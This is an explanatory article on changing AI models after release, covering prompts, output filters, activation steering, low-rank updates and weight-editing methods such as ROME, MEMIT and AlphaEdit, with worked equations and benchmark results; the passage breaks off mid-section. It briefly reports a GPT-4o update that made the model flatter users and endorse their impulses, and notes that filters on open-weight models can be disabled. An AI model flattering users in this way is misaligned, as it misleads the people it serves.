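# Changing AI models after release: editing, unlearning, patching and shared control

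## What can be changed in an AI model after its release?

Modifying an AI model after release means changing how it behaves after its developer has made it available. The change can be as small as adding a sentence to the model's instructions or as large as replacing the model with a different one. The developer, a company that builds a product on the model, or someone who has downloaded a copy can make changes. Who can make a given change depends on how the developer released the model and which part of the system it affects.

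### Inside a model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one fragment of a word (a token) at a time. It does this with a neural network, which consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers that each pass their results to the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two neurons. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes an error, over billions or trillions of examples. When training ends, the weights stop changing and the developer can save them as a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

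Activations are the signals that pass through a network as it processes an input. Unlike weights, they change with each input. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) focuses on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 32 layers and 9,216 neurons in each layer's main processing block. The model computes about 295,000 of these signals afresh for every token, while its roughly four billion weights stay the same.

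A prompt is the text a user supplies. A system prompt is text that the operator of a service puts before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set the model's role, rules and background facts. Both are only input to the model, so they change its activations but not its weights.

Fine-tuning does alter the weights, because it resumes training on a smaller set of examples. In its full form it can move every weight, and the result is a second file as large as the first. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 gigabytes for each adapted version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form, the low-rank update. It freezes a table of weights W₀ and trains only an addition to it:

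W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is very small. In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers; with r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Hu and colleagues applied the method to two matrices in each layer, which cut the file for an adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. These small files work only with the original model, but a hundred of them can share one copy of it.

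### Hosted models, open-weight models and an outdated dose

Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

Suppose that a network of clinics runs an open-weight medical model on its own machines to draft letters and answer staff questions about medicines. A year later, the drug regulator halves the maximum dose of a common drug, but the model still gives the old figure. The choice of model is realistic. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) recommends MedGemma, Google's family of open-weight medical models, over hosted models for anyone who needs a frozen model for documentation and reliability, a model that runs offline, or full control over its adaptation. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models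 on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a base that "providers can't change or deprecate" among the benefits of open weights. Because the clinics chose a model that providers can't change, it will keep giving the old dose until somebody acts.

### The places where a change can go

The clinics could start by changing the text the model receives. They could add a line with the new dose to the system prompt in minutes, and delete it to undo the change. OpenAI changed a system prompt in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff rewrote the prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce this behavior. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

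*MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling model behaviour, notes that the results of prompting can depend on the prompt writer's skill. Each correction also has to be repeated in every request, where it takes up room in the input. Developers can reduce this by keeping facts in an external database and inserting only the relevant entries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access to such databases and further fine-tuning among the ways developers keep models current without repeating the main training.

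A filter is a separate program that checks each of the model's answers and blocks or replaces the bad ones. The clinics' filter might look for the drug's name near the old figure. It would catch only the forms of the error that its author had thought of. Filters are common on hosted models, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially disable them. This isn't a problem for the clinics, who want the filter, but it matters when a change is meant to constrain people who don't want it.

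A learned prefix is like a system prompt written in numbers instead of words. Training searches for a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that produces the wanted behaviour when placed before the input, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Like ordinary text, a prefix uses up input length. Hu and colleagues suspected that this was one reason the technique performed worse than others.

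Activation steering reaches further in. In the common recipe, which *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, a developer runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite. The developer subtracts the second set's average activations from the first's, and the difference is a vector v. A piece of software attached to the running model, called a hook, then adds that vector to the activations x at a chosen layer:

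x → x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Removing the hook restores the original model, because its weights were never changed. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a steering vector is at most one five-thousandth the size of a retrained model's weights. The method suits a general tendency, such as refusing more often, but it is much less clear what direction would represent something as specific as "half the old dose".

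Changes to the weights include fine-tuning, low-rank updates and model editing, which targets a single fact or behaviour. They affect every input without any extra text. According to *MetaSteer*, they require more training and may damage unrelated abilities. Locality is the extent to which a change avoids such damage. A low-rank update is easy to reverse, since subtracting the update BA recovers the original weights. Reversing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the earlier weights.

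The last resort is to replace the model. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a clinic would have to adopt a newer release from someone else. Google has published a newer version of MedGemma. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of the same modest size, four billion weights, that can also interpret three-dimensional scans and series of images taken over time. A clinic that switches receives every difference between the two models at once, with no assurance that the new model gives a different dose.

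| Place of the change | Cost | How to undo it | Who can make it: hosted model | Who can make it: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or inserted facts | Minutes of writing; input length on every request | Delete the text | Provider; business customers for their own products | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Output filter | Building the checker; extra computing for each answer | Switch it off | Provider; customers for what their own users see | Anyone who runs a copy |
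| Learned prefix | A training run; input length on every request | Remove the prefix | In general, only the provider | Anyone with the weights and some examples |
| Activations | Contrasting examples; a very small file | Remove the hook | In general, only the provider | Anyone with the weights and some examples |
| Weights | Training or editing; risk to other abilities | Subtract the update, or reload the old file | Provider; customers where it sells tuning | Anyone with the weights and enough hardware |
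| Whole model | A new model, or retesting someone else's | Return to the old model, if it still exists | Provider | Each holder, for its own copies |

Customers' ability to change the weights of hosted models varies by provider, and one of the largest has recently narrowed it. Google sells fine-tuning as a service. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of examples (Google advises at least 100 to 500), chooses an adapter size and starts the job. This method, which Google Cloud calls adapter tuning, updates a relatively small subset of the model's weights. The customer then uses the tuned model on Google's servers.

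OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example of a model that customers could fine-tune through an interface. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently used a tuned model lost it in July. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

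When a provider retires a model, customers have to stop using it whether or not they want to. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless there are safety or compliance concerns, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. It will retire the original August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. A clinic that had tested its letters on that version would have to test them again on another. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it without such a deadline.

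### Facts, knowledge, dispositions and abilities

People who want to fix a model may want different things. One is to correct a fact, replacing an old answer with a new one. The correction can be tested against a right answer, but other answers that depend on it must change too. For example, if a drug's maximum dose falls, so does the number of tablets in a week's supply.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model without replacing it with a new answer, so that the model can no longer produce material such as a patient's records or instructions for a weapon. Success is hard to confirm because a question that nobody tried might still bring the material out.

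A disposition is a tendency that shows across many subjects, like the flattery in GPT-4o. In *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), an interview from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the researcher Eric Mitchell described a public dialogue model whose replies about vaccines were consistently negative. Mitchell's proposed repair would make the model a little more positive on that topic without adding new facts about vaccines, and Mitchell thought this less clear-cut than a factual update. It is unclear how much more positive the replies should be and who should decide, because there is no official value to use, as there is for a dose.

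Adding an ability, such as reading three-dimensional scans, usually takes new examples and further training. The model has little old behaviour to overwrite, but the training can still make it worse at tasks it used to do well.

The clinics might do better to change a disposition than a fact, even though their problem looks factual. The model would then refer staff to the current formulary (the official list of medicines and doses) whenever a question involves a dose. This would also cover next year's revision, but it would annoy a doctor who wanted the dose itself.

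### Why there is no line to correct

When ordinary software prints the wrong dose of a drug, a programmer can find the figure in the source code, correct it and trace which other parts of the program use it. An AI model's file contains billions of numbers, called parameters, with no separate entry for the drug. The model calculates the dose through many layers of these parameters, many of which also help produce answers about other drugs and non-medical subjects. Mitchell said in the Stanford HAI interview that when a model makes a mistake, developers do not know which parameters to adjust.

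Training uses the gradient, which a computer calculates from an example with the right answer. It gives the direction to move each weight in the network to make that answer more likely. This offers some guidance for editing, but it does not identify which weights can be moved safely. Mitchell illustrated two ways an edit can go wrong with the example of Rishi Sunak, then the new British prime minister. If the edit adjusts too little, the model names Sunak only in reply to one particular wording of the question. If it adjusts too much, the model also names him as prime minister of India.

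An edit to a model can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose a model used in a clinic is edited because a drug's maximum dose has been halved. If the edit is too narrow, the model gives the new maximum when a nurse asks for it but puts the old one in a discharge letter. If the edit is too broad, the model also halves the maximum for a related drug whose limit hasn't changed. The second error is probably more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to look for it.

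### What would count as a fix?

A pharmacist at the clinics would consider the fault fixed when the model gives the right dose wherever a dose matters, including in direct answers, calculations by body weight, letters, and every language the staff use. Its answers about every other drug should stay the same. An engineer might settle for less, such as a filter that stops the old figure from reaching anyone. Patients would be about as safe when the filter was installed, but less safe once someone copied the model to a new machine and forgot to include it.

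Other people hold the same weights, and their needs differ. The clinics' correction would be an error for a hospital in a country whose regulator has kept the old limit. A downstream modifier, meaning a company that has fine-tuned the model for its own product, may have changed the weights that the correction relies on. The original developer could publish a corrected version for everyone but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, cannot guarantee that users adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all its users.

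The clinics are better placed to check changes than a hosted model's customers. They can keep the old and new files and put the same questions to both as often as they like, and no provider can alter either file between tests. They have to test the answers because comparing the files would show only which numbers differ, not what the model says about doses. The pharmacist knows the correct dose, the engineer knows how to run a thousand variants of a question, and only the ward staff know which questions they actually ask. The developer knows most about how the model was made but may never learn that the clinics exist.

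## How can a single fact be rewritten in a model's weights?

The most studied way to change one fact in a model, called locate-then-edit, is to find the weights involved in recalling the fact and alter only those. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The team built ROME mainly to study how models store knowledge. Many later methods follow the same general steps but calculate the weight change differently.

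ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For the clinics, the subject is the drug, the relation is "has a maximum daily dose of", and the object is the old figure. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object.

### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token of the input. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to a token's hidden state, and then a feed-forward block adds an output computed from that token's state alone.

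Causal tracing, the "locate" step, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a good model completes with "Seattle". On the first run, the researcher saves every hidden state. On the second, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". On the third, the researcher keeps the same noise but restores one saved state, at one token and one layer. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that state contributes. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of these contributions.

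Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect at that token. Restoring their outputs over ten neighbouring layers recovered 6.6 points, while doing the same for attention recovered 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in the subject's name and add facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the sentence.

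### A layer as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward block contains two matrices. The first expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, and a simple non-linear function adjusts that list. The second matrix, W, then compresses it. ROME edits only W, treating the list that enters W as a key, k, and the list that comes out as a value, v = Wk. In the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, a key has 14,336 numbers.

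In ROME's view, the same matrix, W, turns every key into its value. There are infinitely many possible keys, and changing W for one of them can change the values of others. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this view with an older one in which each neuron holds one key and one value, so a layer has a fixed number of entries.

To edit a fact, ROME requires a key k∗ for the subject and a value v∗ for the new answer. It computes k∗ by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the keys at the name's last token. The key therefore represents the drug rather than the question about it. After the edit, the layer returns the new value wherever the drug's name produces that key, including in questions about side effects.

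To choose v∗, ROME replaces the block's output at the subject's last token with an adjustable vector and uses gradient descent, the procedure behind ordinary training, to find values that make the new object likely. A second term in the search penalises any change in how the model continues "[subject] is a", which helps the model go on treating the drug as a drug. The search produces only the vector v∗ and doesn't change any weights.

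### The rank-one update

ROME then replaces W with a new matrix W′:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The first bracket is the gap between the wanted value and the value that W gives now. C is a square matrix that summarises the keys ordinary text produces. It equals KKᵀ, where each column of K is one such key, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The top of the fraction is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a matrix of rank one, like a low-rank update with r = 1. The bottom is a single number that scales the change so that W′k∗ equals v∗ exactly.

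The formula follows from a least-squares problem. Assume that training left W as the best fit between the old keys K and their values V, meaning that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. The edited matrix should minimise the same error while also meeting the condition W′k∗ = v∗. The standard method for a condition of this kind introduces an unknown column Λ and gives

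W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Substituting this into the condition W′k∗ = v∗ gives Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

A layer with two numbers per key shows what the update does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer returns every key unchanged as its value. The drug has the key k∗ = (1, 0), and the new dose corresponds to the value v∗ = (0, 1). The gap between the new value and the current one is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). C⁻¹k∗ is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so the update has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

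The drug's key now returns (0, 1), as intended, and an unrelated drug with the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But the edit is too broad, because it also changes the output for a related drug with the key (0.8, 0.6) from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). In general, the edit shifts the output for another key k by a fraction of the gap equal to (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗). Here the fraction is 0.8, because the related drug's key overlaps with the edited one by that amount.

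The matrix C partly protects related facts from the edit. In the example, C is the identity because the sample contains the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. If the sample also contained nine copies of the related drug's key, (0.8, 0.6), the formula would reduce that drug's share of the gap from 0.8 to about 0.19. ROME therefore changes the output less for keys that resemble common ones in the Wikipedia sample, but this would do little to protect a rarely mentioned medicine.

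A very small denominator can also damage the model by making the update enormous. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with the one-token subject "China". The denominator was about a thousand times smaller than normal, and the update was about a thousand times larger. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Edits with a longer subject, or with a one-token subject in the middle of the prompt, did not cause this damage.

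### The criteria for a good edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by four criteria: reliability, generalisation, locality and general capabilities (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*). The table defines them and gives a related measurement from Meng and colleagues, who compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer. They edited GPT-2 XL separately for each of 7,500 records from CounterFact, their collection of deliberately false facts.

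| Criterion | What it requires | Before editing | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The new answer to the question used for the edit | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Generalisation | The new answer to rewordings and in new contexts | 24.7% | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| Locality | The old answers to unrelated questions | 78.1% | 75.4% | 40.4% |
| Preserved general ability | Language, reasoning and other skills as good as before (here, only a score for varied wording) | 626.6 | 621.9 | 607.1 |

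Fine-tuning matched ROME on the edited question but made many answers about similar subjects wrong. In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model edited with ROME generated text in which Curie collaborated with a physician, and it kept Robert Millikan's field as physics. Some of the other editing methods also changed Millikan's field to medicine.

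These percentages are easier to achieve than they look. An edit counts as reliable when the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write something else. This is why the unedited model scores 22.2% on false facts. The score for varied wording is also a weak measure of general ability. That score barely changed under ROME, yet 15 volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from a more cautious form of fine-tuning.

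Many authors call locality "specificity", while Benz and colleagues use "locality" for an edit that touches few weights. An edit can touch few weights and still lack locality in the sense used here. In the worked example, changing only one column of one matrix also altered the model's output for a related drug.

Meng and colleagues did not study ROME on logical knowledge or on numerical knowledge, such as a maximum dose. They also found that the model stores each direction of a fact separately, so teaching it the drug's new maximum dose does not teach it which drug has that maximum.

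### Writing many facts at once

ROME inserts facts one at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from it, solves for a whole batch together. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts, V₁ their wanted values, and R = V₁ − WK₁ the gaps. The update to one layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ plays the same part as ROME's C, multiplied by a number that sets how heavily old knowledge counts against new.

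*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new fact as a strict condition, whereas MEMIT adds the error on new facts to the error on old ones and minimises the total. In the earlier example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the drug's key under MEMIT returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. The related drug's value moves half as far as it did under ROME, to (0.4, 1).

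MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce for each fact. It then edits layer 3 to make a sixth of the needed change, measures the change that remains, edits layer 4 to make a fifth of that, and continues in this way up to layer 8. It has to measure again after each edit because changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next.

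Meng and colleagues used this method to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in about seven and a half hours. The new object became more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% when they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row. For small numbers of edits, ROME's changes carried over better to rewordings, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's strict condition.

### Protecting chosen keys

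*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the compromise with a rule that the update must have no effect on a chosen set of keys. If K₀ holds those keys, the method allows only updates Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0. These updates make up the (left) null space of K₀. The method enforces the rule with a projection matrix P, which removes any part of an update that would act on the protected keys.

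Suppose the pharmacist wants to protect the related drug from the earlier example, whose key is p = (0.8, 0.6). The projection is P = I − ppᵀ, where I is the identity, and its rows are (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). Projecting the edited drug's key k∗ gives Pk∗ = (0.36, −0.48). Dividing by k∗ᵀPk∗ = 0.36 gives (1, −4/3), which replaces (1, 0) in the ROME update. The gap is still (−1, 1), so the update has rows (−1, 4/3) and (1, −4/3), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 4/3) and (1, −1/3).

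| Key | Original value | After ROME | After ROME, with nine copies of (0.8, 0.6) in the sample | After null-space projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited drug (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Related drug (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.61, 0.79) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Unrelated drug (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −0.02) | (1.33, −0.33) |

The related drug now keeps its old value, but the unrelated drug, which ROME did not affect, no longer does. The method protects only the keys on its list. Adding the unrelated drug to the list would make any edit impossible, because a two-column matrix is fully determined by its outputs for two independent keys. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they can protect many more keys and still be edited, though each independent key on the list leaves less room for edits.

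The table also shows that weighting and projection are closely related. As the sample contains more copies of the related drug's key, ROME's result approaches that of projection. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this relationship in a single objective, with one weight for the error on new facts and another for the error on old ones. The objective gives ROME as the first weight grows without limit, and AlphaEdit as the second does.

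The published version of AlphaEdit differs from the exact calculation above in ways that weaken both of its guarantees. It adds a penalty on the size of the update, so the edit stores the new fact only partly. With the same numbers, the edited drug's key would return about (0.74, 0.26) instead of (0, 1). *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same lead authors, shows that MEMIT's single-fact update also closes only part of the gap, and that how much it closes depends on the key.

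The protection is also approximate. Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 facts on Wikipedia. Those keys extend at least slightly in almost every direction, so the method treats a direction as free when their extent in it falls below a small threshold. An edit can therefore disturb protected facts a little. Facts outside the sample are protected only if their keys happen to lie in the protected directions. For the clinics, choosing the list takes medical knowledge, because a sample of Wikipedia may not cover the drugs that staff are most likely to confuse with the edited one. A pharmacist could name those drugs.

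The calculation also assumes that W's output goes straight into the hidden state, but Google's Gemma 2 rescales the block's output first. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, suggest that this is why AlphaEdit failed on that model. They did reproduce its main editing scores on the three models its developers had used. They also found that the protection held for about 3,000 successive edits but had weakened by 5,000.

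### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's first step assumes that the way to change a fact is to edit the layer where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues supported this assumption by showing that, on average, edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best in the middle layers, close to the layers identified by tracing.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works better at layers where tracing finds more of that fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to overwrite each one at nine different layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

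ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. That might explain the finding, but the finding also held when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on rewordings and neighbouring facts, when they used other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened a fact. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

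They still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. They attribute the mismatch to information building up over many layers, so that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, the choice among those layers matters little, and tracing each fact separately is unnecessary.

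Later work mostly supports the critics on the choice of layer. Benz and colleagues traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. That is only a handful of prompts, but a method that edits one layer needs a result that doesn't change with the wording. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them out. Other work still relies on tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-J, formulas and descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and particular instances of the rule in layers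 13 to 15. Its method therefore edits the two groups of layers separately.

A successful edit is also weak evidence of where the model kept the behaviour, because edits at random locations can work very well, according to *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). The edit may not replace the old fact either. When Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, "Germany" became the model's leading candidate at layer 24, whereas the first sign of South Africa in the unedited model appeared at layer 39. The new answer seems to take a different route through the model from the old one. An engineer at the clinics would do better to try several layers and test the answers than to trust a trace.

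### Learned editors and side memories

The editor MEND, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2021, trains a second, smaller network to produce the update instead of using tracing or a formula. This network learns from many practice edits to turn the gradient for a new fact into an update that is neither too narrow nor too broad. Its training rewards the new answer on rewordings and penalises changes to unrelated answers. Once trained, the network is fast. Meng and colleagues timed 10,000 edits at 98 seconds, although so many edits at once had almost no effect on the model's answers.

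MEND stores the editing network and, after each edit, the model's altered weights. It does not check whether an edit applies to a question, since the new weights act on every input. Its locality, or how well an edit leaves other facts unchanged, depends on what the editing network learned. When Meng and colleagues trained MEND on CounterFact facts, its edits carried over to 97.0% of rewordings, but the model kept the right answer for only 5.5% of neighbouring subjects.

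Another family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate memory. For each query, the system must check whether a stored edit applies, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

SERAC, also by Mitchell and colleagues, stores edits as written examples. A trained classifier compares each incoming question with them. If it finds a match, a separate small model answers using the stored edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. For the clinics, SERAC would store the new dose in a readable line that a pharmacist could check. The classifier would still have to detect that a request for a discharge letter involves the dose.

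GRACE stores pairs of vectors at one layer of the model. The first vector in a pair is the activation that the edited question produced there, and the second is a replacement that leads to the new answer. When a later question produces an activation within a set distance of a stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement. Increasing this distance applies the edit to more rewordings of the question, but also to more questions that merely resemble it.

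WISE copies one feed-forward matrix and trains only the copy on the edits. Jung and colleagues describe the original matrix as a main memory for the original knowledge and the copy as a side memory for the edited knowledge. A router chooses between them by measuring how much the two matrices' outputs differ for a question. If the difference is above a threshold, the router sends the question through the edited copy.

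With any of these memories, the clinics could undo all their edits by disconnecting it, and with SERAC or GRACE they could also delete a single entry. However, every query takes extra computation and, as with a filter, the correction is lost if someone copies the model without the memory.

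## How reliable are weight edits, and how many can a model take?

Papers on model editing have often reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such rates hold in ordinary use. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, kept those that a model answered wrongly, and used six editing methods to correct the answers. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. Under the usual tests, the methods succeeded about 96% of the time. When an edited Llama 2 model with seven billion weights answered freely, the average success rate was 38.5%.

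The usual tests rely on teacher forcing, which feeds the model the right answer as it goes along. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with "Albert", the test counts an error but then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" easy to predict. The test also stops once it reaches the length of the right answer, so it misses anything the model would have written after that.

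Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and the eight-billion-weight Llama 3. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and the ROME column uses a refined version of ROME.

| Test condition | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
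| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

ROME's performance fell most at the last step. The edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with repetition or errors. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model wrote "April 1st", the answer the edit had stored, but then wrongly added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. A clinic's model that gave the new dose and then a second, incorrect one might be no safer than before the edit.

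Real corrections also arrive over time. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success across the methods and three models fell to 9.3%. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Those edited with FT-M answered 40.5% correctly, but none kept more than about 20% of its answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all of those answers but taught the models almost nothing. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but it still scored below 30%. Its earlier success with 10,000 facts was measured only by whether the new answer became more probable than the old one.

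Newer methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Jung and colleagues made thousands of successive edits to Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. AlphaEdit scored 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% when the model answered freely. Their method, GLIME, scored 93.7% and 83.0%. GLIME trains on each new fact together with a few earlier edits and with pairs of better and worse answers to unrelated prompts. It also removes from each update the directions that earlier edits relied on.

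### When one fact changes, others should follow

If a model is edited to name a country's new leader, its answers about the leader's spouse and party must change too, but its answer about the capital must not. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for these consequences and a test collection called RippleEdits. It reports that the leading editing methods of the time often failed to make the related changes. MQuAKE, another test collection from that year, uses multi-hop questions, which require a chain of two or more facts.

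Edited models still struggle with multi-hop questions, which require combining an edited fact with other facts. On a corrected version of MQuAKE, Jung and colleagues found that accuracy on these questions was 18.4% with GLIME and 7.9% with AlphaEdit, far below the scores on the edited facts themselves. A clinic's model could therefore state the new maximum dose but still calculate a week's supply of tablets from the old one.

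*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both wanted and unwanted ripples in GPT-J. On average across five editors, the model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but lost the right answer for 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit did the most damage, at 71.2%, despite its list of protected keys. These loss rates are much worse than ROME's locality score on CounterFact, probably because many of the facts at risk here concern the same subject as the edit and so share its key. For example, editing a player's team can easily disturb the same player's nationality.

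Wanted and unwanted ripples are hard to separate because one matrix produces both. Suppose an edited matrix W′ must give two facts with keys k₁ and k₂ the values v₁ and v₂. Then

W′(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂

If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values are 1 apart, W′ must stretch the difference tenfold. It will also stretch other inputs in that direction. In the experiments, damage was more common when the facts to be preserved lay close to the edited key or to one another. Huang and colleagues treat this as a correlation because they did not vary the spacing themselves.

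The method chooses new values for the edit and its consequences together before changing any weights, and it rejects the edit if too many of those values fail to produce the intended answers. This improved both propagation and preservation by at least 7.0%. The method needs a list of consequences, which it generates from logical rules, but a pharmacist could write a more dependable list for an edit to a drug dose.

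### Why a long sequence of edits can ruin a model

Keys often overlap, so a later edit can damage an earlier one. Liu and colleagues, in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. In both Llama 3 and GPT-J, the strongest 1% of directions accounted for more than 23% of the total strength, measured by singular values. Their editor keeps updates out of the directions where keys are most concentrated, and relaxes the remaining protection for facts that are hard to write. They report that it stayed effective over 10,000 successive edits on three models.

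The weights can also grow until the model stops working. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, by Liu and colleagues, derives limits on this growth for three ways of making t edits:

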